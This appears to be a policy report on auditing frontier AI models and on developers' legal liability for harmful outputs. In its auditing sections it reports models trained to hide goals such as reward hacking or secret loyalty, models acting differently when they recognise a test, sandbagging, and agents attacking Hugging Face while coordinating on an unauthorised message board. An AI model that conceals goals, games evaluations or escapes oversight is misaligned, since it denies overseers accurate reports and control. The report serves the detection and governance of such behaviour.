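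### Does looking inside help?

In early 2024, most audits of leading models relied on black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors also needed the model's internals and the developer's documents, code and data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) described black-box access as well suited to AI because an auditor can easily query a system repeatedly. It also called such access the minimum for any audit, which is compatible with the argument that auditors need more.

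*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a test of this question that Anthropic ran in 2025. During post-training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's replies, and its scoring may have odd biases. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about such biases, for instance that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these biases. It ended up trying to get high scores from reward models generally, including in ways the researchers had never rewarded.

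Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Anthropic had trained it. Three could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing replies, and using software that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

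This is some evidence for giving auditors deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The data also contained documents that nearly revealed the answer, which a real developer's data might not. Anthropic had planted a fault and wanted to see whether people could find it, whereas an outside auditor may face a company that would prefer it to find nothing, and may have to determine whether there is a fault to find.

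In a larger experiment, however, the auditor's best tool needed no access to the model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. The auditor, itself an AI model, had ten guesses per investigation. It named the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with its best tool, which used a second model to write varied opening texts for the tested model to continue. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models, made almost no difference with others, and in one case made the auditor much worse.

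Weights may still be useful to auditors. The AI auditor was a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, and human experts might do better. It also never saw the training data. The experiment suggests that Anthropic's three teams had a relatively easy target, because their model was trained on documents about its behaviour, and such models proved easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour. A right to inspect weights won't achieve much unless the auditor also has good methods and enough time.

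### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also assumed that a system's answers to an auditor reflect how it behaves in practice. This is no longer a safe assumption, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in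 May.

Models do not necessarily behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results a great deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real work also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

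So a test can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a model looked safer. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, so it is only weak evidence. The result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears, because the added line also told the model what the benchmark measured.

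Auditors should be equally careful about accusing a model of underperforming on purpose. The experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a demanding standard, under which a team won outright only if it identified every deliberately underperforming model with at least 90% confidence, avoided accusing any of the others, and presented evidence that a referee could follow. Unlike the referee in a game, nobody in a real audit knows the right answer.

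Better tests will help, but an auditor can also use evidence that doesn't depend on disguising a test as real use. Records of real use are probably the best such evidence, since they show what the model did outside a test. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because they work at OpenAI and had these records. An outside auditor would want to draw its own sample rather than rely on the company's selection.

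Auditors can also learn from incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. This is evidence of real behaviour, but an auditor who relies on incidents learns about a danger only after it has appeared.

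Auditors can learn things from staff and internal documents that they could not learn by prompting a model. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors the agents its own employees use. They read the company's code and documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' work the system monitors. They also found several previously unknown weaknesses, which a customer with an account could not have looked for.

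### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | A claim it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
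| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; full safety documents; samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own rules for this release" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
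| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | "The company has carried out no undisclosed training above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; records that reveal tampering; surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

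The first two levels are good at catching mistakes and carelessness but unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. These sums are trivial for the largest developers, so cost is a poor reason for them to refuse. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for them.

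The upper levels matter most to people who want a ban. An enforceable obligation can start with weaker audits and improve, but a treaty between rivals may collapse once one side suspects that an inspector missed something. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would need something like AAL-4, because the United States and China would each expect the other to cheat. Even a national pause needs AAL-3 to catch secret training, unless the government has other ways of finding it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

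### How far practice has got

At the end of 2025, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. Most outside testers had only black-box access, often briefly. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, eight days for a biosecurity group's tests of GPT-5.5, and less than a week for Apollo Research and UK AISI to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with a week can run a prepared set of questions but has little time to follow up on unexpected answers.

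Timing also determines which version an auditor tests. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch to address a problem, and its own tests found that the final version worked. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify this final configuration. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own tests of the version it released.

Auditors gained deeper access in the second half of 2026. Rein and Kaufman's exercise involved the kind of access AAL-2 requires, though only for three weeks and for one monitoring system. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR,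 Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors.

The pilot looks narrower than the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more ambitious project, in which six Apollo staff are to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, testing and internal use.

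Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but they know about the problem partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Every audit contract should include that right, because readers who don't know what the auditor was refused may mistake a failure to find problems for proof that none exist.

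As of December 2026, auditing practice has reached AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2, and it still depends largely on developers' goodwill. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but a private auditor gets only the access the developer agrees to in the contract, and the developer often pays for the audit.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have a serious security objection to deep access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and each outsider with access to the weights adds another way they could leak. Testing can also do harm even if nothing is stolen. In August OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The same month UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people.

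UK AISI's response is a reasonable model for other auditors. It paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume by October, though some work remained. A law could require anyone who tests a dangerous model, including its developer, to take the same precautions.

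Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting the weights by having auditors work in the developer's building or on monitored computers that the developer supplies. But a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. One answer is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the auditor can run a test without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

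Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because other industries have had to solve the same problem. Companies considering a merger often let a "clean team" examine confidential files and keep its members away from decisions in which they could misuse what they learn. An AI auditor could similarly let one small group see the training methods and another see the safety records. The regulator and the company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter one. Rein and Kaufman's exercise worked roughly like this, producing a 61-page internal report for OpenAI and a much more general public account.

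The developer needs a chance to check the public version of the report for secrets, which METR (2026) considers very reasonable. This check could turn into a negotiation about the conclusions. A contract can prevent that by requiring the developer to mark each passage it wants removed and give a reason, and by appointing an independent person to settle disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, so refusing to show test records would make the report less favorable.

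Privacy is the hardest of the three to protect, because the records that best reveal a model's real behaviour contain other people's conversations. An auditor can often avoid reading them by sending a program to run on the company's computers and return only totals, such as how many notes doctors corrected because they listed the wrong drug. People then need to read only a small sample, with names removed or with the users' consent. But removing too much information can hide the error. A dose that is right for an adult may be fatal for a child, so a clinician checking the scribe's note has to know the patient's age.

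## Do mandatory audits change what companies do?

An auditor with all the access it needs may still be lenient with the company that pays it. Illinois will be the first American state to make large frontier developers hire outside auditors, but those audits do not start until 2028. For now, the evidence on whether compulsory audits work comes from hiring software in New York, online platforms in the EU and factories in western India.

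### The audit Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the law's yearly audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which covers the developer's safety framework and its public reports on new models. The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section and explain any material departure from it. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe, or check whether the developer reported incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. The audit is also easier to pass if the developer's framework makes only vague promises.

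The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The law does not require developers to change auditors periodically, nor does it require anyone to check the auditor's work.

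Auditors will get all the materials they reasonably need, although the developer can make them read confidential documents on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report must name the people who did the work, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the method and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive passages blacked out, and explain why it removed them. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for the report, but the developer can black out passages in their copy too, so they might need a subpoena to see the rest.

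A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, so the first fine may be no higher than the cost of the audit.

### A promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed on dates. Each is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls,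 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract that day, regardless of what the contract lets the auditor see.

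*OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus* (Dobler, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already engaged its four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and finds that plausible. But the accord calls for an auditor to monitor model safety, which sounds like continuing work across a company's models, while Transluce and Apollo Research have short assignments on specific questions. Auditors hired under the accord would also need the right to describe publicly the limits on their work, as Apollo secured.

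### Evaluators assigned by California

AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. It would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally, and would have 24 hours to report incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

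The state could act on the evaluators' findings. Newsweek reports that California's emergency services office could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and expects something similar to pass. Congress could still intervene, since one federal draft would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models.

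A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, and would require independent verification of the figures. Checking these figures is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, because computers can log what they run.

California has also begun to regulate the evaluators. In September Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month in favour of such standards. The state is still trying to solve problems that include conflicts of interest.

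### New York's missing audits

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory AI audits, though mostly of predictive systems. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain software to screen applicants for jobs or promotions to obtain an independent bias audit each year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators often treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so publishing a low ratio may increase an employer's risk of being sued.

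For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The study could not show whether the 95% of employers for whom no audit was found were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only when the software's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrules a human one. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice is lawful.

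The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller reported that the department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. Complaints are a poor way to detect these breaches, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

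Illinois has avoided the worst of this problem. Its thresholds for computation and revenue make clear who is covered, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed their disclosure statements. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audits on developers' websites. So few companies are large enough to qualify that an unlisted one would also be easy to notice.

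An employer in New York can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the software without breaking the city's audit law. Neither investigation measured whether employers had made their software fairer, so the findings show how well the law was followed and enforced, not whether it reduced discrimination.

### What auditors of online platforms could not judge

The EU's yearly audits of large online platforms are closer to what frontier developers will face. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Some of these companies also develop frontier models, and many of their duties under the Act concern assessing and reducing broad risks to society.

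The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses its auditor, usually from large accounting and consulting firms that would like to sell it other services later.

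Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors found that the platforms complied with most of the duties examined, but gave several of the largest a negative overall opinion, which requires only one failed duty. So auditors do not always approve of everything a client does, even though they depend on its fee. A platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

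Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent, but it meant the audits didn't address some of the questions the public most wanted answered. Auditors also struggled with vague duties. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children, but there was no accepted standard for judging whether a platform's measures were effective. Auditors could verify that a company had written a risk assessment and held the required meetings, but they often relied on the company's own definitions of unclear terms.

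It is hard to know how much these audits changed the platforms. The companies announced improvements in response, but the Commission was also investigating several of the companies then, and there was no similar group of unaudited platforms to compare them with.

### Honest reports and cleaner factories

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence of cause and effect. The state required many industrial plants to get a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

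Chance determined which plants kept the old system. At the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned the auditors at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

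Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that badly exceeded the limits, so owners had reason to fear an honest report. The regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

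The changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. But some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem with the old system was its incentives, not the auditors' competence. A rule like the one in Illinois, which only stops the fee from depending on the result, would leave the strongest of those incentives in place, because the company would still decide whether to hire the auditor again.

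More checking is not enough by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, published in 2018, reports a second experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists. They roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants and found little effect on average pollution. Inspectors had already been using what they knew to visit the worst polluters, and the extra visits were less well targeted.

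### How far Gujarat resembles AI

Testing an AI scribe is fairly similar to testing a chimney's emissions, in that both produce a number that an authority can compare with a limit and a second team can check by repeating the test. Suppose an auditor falsifies five results and a second team rechecks a fifth of all results at random. The chance of catching at least one false result is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If the auditor falsifies ten, the chance rises to about 89%. An auditor that could lose its licence over one false result would have good reason to be honest.

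Rechecking works less well for the Illinois audit, because two honest auditors could read the same safety framework and disagree about whether a developer had followed it. A second auditor's different conclusion would not prove the first had lied.

Auditors in Gujarat also knew how to measure smoke and often chose to misreport it. An honest auditor of a frontier model may still miss a dangerous behaviour, as the AI auditor in the AuditBench experiment did in 42% of investigations even with its best tool. Better incentives would not prevent such misses, though they would encourage auditors to admit how little their tests could rule out.

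Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only about five companies lead the development of frontier models and few organisations can examine them. Many people qualified to examine these models have worked for a developer, hope to, or know its staff.

### Who should choose the auditor?

Lawmakers can separate the choice of auditor from the payment, as the Gujarat trial did.

| Who chooses | Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
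|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Illinois; EU platform audits | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | July FRONTIER Act | Auditors may compete on leniency unless the authority checks their work |
| An authority, at random | All audited companies, through a common fund | Gujarat trial | Needs several qualified auditors with no conflicts |
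| An authority, using its own staff | Mainly taxpayers | SAFE AI Act | Hiring experts is difficult, and politicians may interfere |

Like the third arrangement, AB 1 would have the state choose the evaluators, but an official would assign them instead of a random draw. The official could pick evaluators friendly to a favoured company or hostile to a disliked one. Drawing at random from a long enough list of qualified organisations would prevent both.

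Deciding who belongs on the list will be contentious. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. A shared worldview is different from a financial interest, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to have learned how to test for it. But they might also overstate the danger when results are ambiguous, just as an auditor who wants a developer's business might understate it. Publishing the method and having a second team repeat some of the tests would help with either bias.

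Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat design without creating a new tax, because its law already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the scheme. The legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge, let the state agency draw the auditor from a vetted list, and set aside part of the money for rechecks. Auditors would have to withdraw if they had recently worked for the developer. Changing the auditor every year would be wasteful, since learning how a developer works takes months. A fixed term of two or three years would avoid that while still removing the hope of renewal.

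### Can a bad audit be worse than none?

Critics worry that an audit can make a dangerous product look safe. Hartzog and colleagues similarly warn that weak safeguards legitimise products that lawmakers ought to prohibit.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, regularly audited the quality procedures of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, and PIP could sell its implants across Europe with a mark of conformity. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Its staff hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits, and the auditors did not test the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. An audit confined to an AI developer's procedures could fail in the same way if the developer's records described tests it had never properly carried out.

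Supporters of audits can reply that without them the public has only the company's word, which may be just as misleading, and that better audits in Gujarat led to less pollution. The Gujarat result is a strong argument for reforming audits, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Every plant in the trial had some kind of audit, so the trial cannot show whether corrupt audits were better or worse than none.

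The risk depends largely on how people use the result. If a hospital reads "substantially complied" as proof that a model is accurate, it may check the scribe's notes less carefully, and the audit will have made patients less safe. Illinois could reduce that risk by requiring auditors to state on the first page of every report that they did not test whether the model is safe, and to list there any records the developer refused to provide.

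## When is a developer liable for a harmful or false output?

Audits don't compensate a patient who took the wrong drug because of a false output, and fines go to the state. To get compensation, the patient has to sue, and most of the law they can use is much older than generative AI. No general rule makes a developer pay for every false output, so the patient has to bring an existing kind of claim, and each kind requires them to prove different things.

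### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | What the claimant must establish | Who usually has to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Anyone whose carelessness contributed, though doctors and other deployers are often the easiest to sue |
| Product liability | The product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the harm | The developer and companies that build products on its model; rarely a hospital that only uses one |
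| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the claimant reached someone else and hurt the claimant's reputation, and in American law the defendant was also at fault | The developer for its own chatbot; a deployer that publishes the output |
| Consumer protection | A business misled its customers or treated them unfairly; private claimants usually also need a resulting loss | Whoever made the misleading claim |
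| Data protection (EU) | Personal data was wrong and the organisation in charge of it did not take reasonable steps to put it right; for compensation, damage resulted | Whoever decides why and how to use the data |

The doctor who approved the scribe's note without reading it is an obvious target for a negligence claim, because doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care. The scribe company is another if it skipped tests that would have exposed the fault. A claim against the developer of the underlying model is harder, because the patient would have to show that a reasonable developer would have made such errors rarer or told the scribe company about them. If everyone took reasonable care and the error happened anyway, a negligence claim fails. American courts sometimes accept the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness, under a doctrine called negligence per se.

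Product liability is often strict, so the patient may not need to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect. Many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Suppose the scribe could have highlighted every drug name that its speech software recognized with low confidence. If that feature was cheap and would have made the doctor check the name, its absence might be a design defect. A wrong drug in one note out of 1,000 is not a defect under this test if no practical design does better. The patient could also claim failure to warn if the developer knew its model confused two drugs and did not tell its customers, but would still have to show that a warning would have changed what happened.

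### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbot characters, in April 2023. He became deeply attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, where the founders had developed similar technology.

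In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. When deciding whether claims can proceed, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the companies were liable. Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. She therefore allowed the product liability claims where they arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas the characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

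Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reads the ruling as extending to chatbots an approach that courts had already taken to social media. Plaintiffs can win jury trials with that approach. In June 2026, a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn a verdict for a young woman who had become addicted to social media as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

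The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), calls the line between an app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what the app does. He also argues that the lack of an age check can't be a defect, since the First Amendment forbids governments to require one online. The Supreme Court weakened the age-check argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages. Goldman's argument about design and content is stronger, especially for false outputs. A patient who complains about a wrong drug name is complaining about a word, so to use the *Garcia* ruling, the patient's lawyers would have to find a missing safeguard that let the error through, such as the highlighting feature.

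The ruling also matters to developers that only supply a model, because Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that this could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model, but the ruling seems narrower. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and substantially helped to integrate it, and the judge said that using technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. A developer that sells ordinary API access to a scribe company has a better defence than one whose engineers helped to build the scribe, unless the model itself was defective.

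The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the companies could rely on their users' rights, but held that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that they are. Her concern was about who is expressing something when software generates the words. Goldman thinks the words are plainly speech, since stringing words together is what speech means. In a brief on the case, the free-speech group FIRE argued that the ruling broke with a tradition of protecting new media. Even if the words are speech, the First Amendment is not a complete defence, because American law allows people to sue over some kinds of speech, including defamation and fraud.

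No higher court will decide the question in this case. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms not given in the court documents, the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports. A settlement is not an admission of liability and sets no precedent, so later claimants can cite only the early ruling from this case.

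### Suits over self-harm, violence and medical advice

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he killed himself, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that their complaint also proposes a safer design. They allege that OpenAI already used technology to block people seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that the safeguard was impossible, though it could argue that cutting off a suicidal person would do more harm than good.

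OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. An earlier illness does not automatically defeat such a claim, because the family need not show that ChatGPT was the only cause. But they must show that a better design would probably have prevented the death, which is difficult to prove for any suicide.

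*Raine* is now part of a much larger group of cases. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that one judge should handle twelve suits against OpenAI together, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes the claimants' summary of eight of them. Five of the eight concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and four use negligence per se. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in all these suits are allegations, and the order to coordinate cases did not rule on their merits.

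Other suits concern harm a user did to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, which his estate claims fed his delusions. A state case deals with her death and a federal case with his. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead. The ruling was procedural and did not decide liability.

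OpenAI faces similar claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It has asked a court to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American courts rarely hold people liable for failing to stop someone else's crime, so the claimants have a stronger case if they argue that ChatGPT itself helped the gunman. A widow argues this in another suit, where OpenAI has also raised free speech as a defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

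Courts can act before they decide who is liable. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation.

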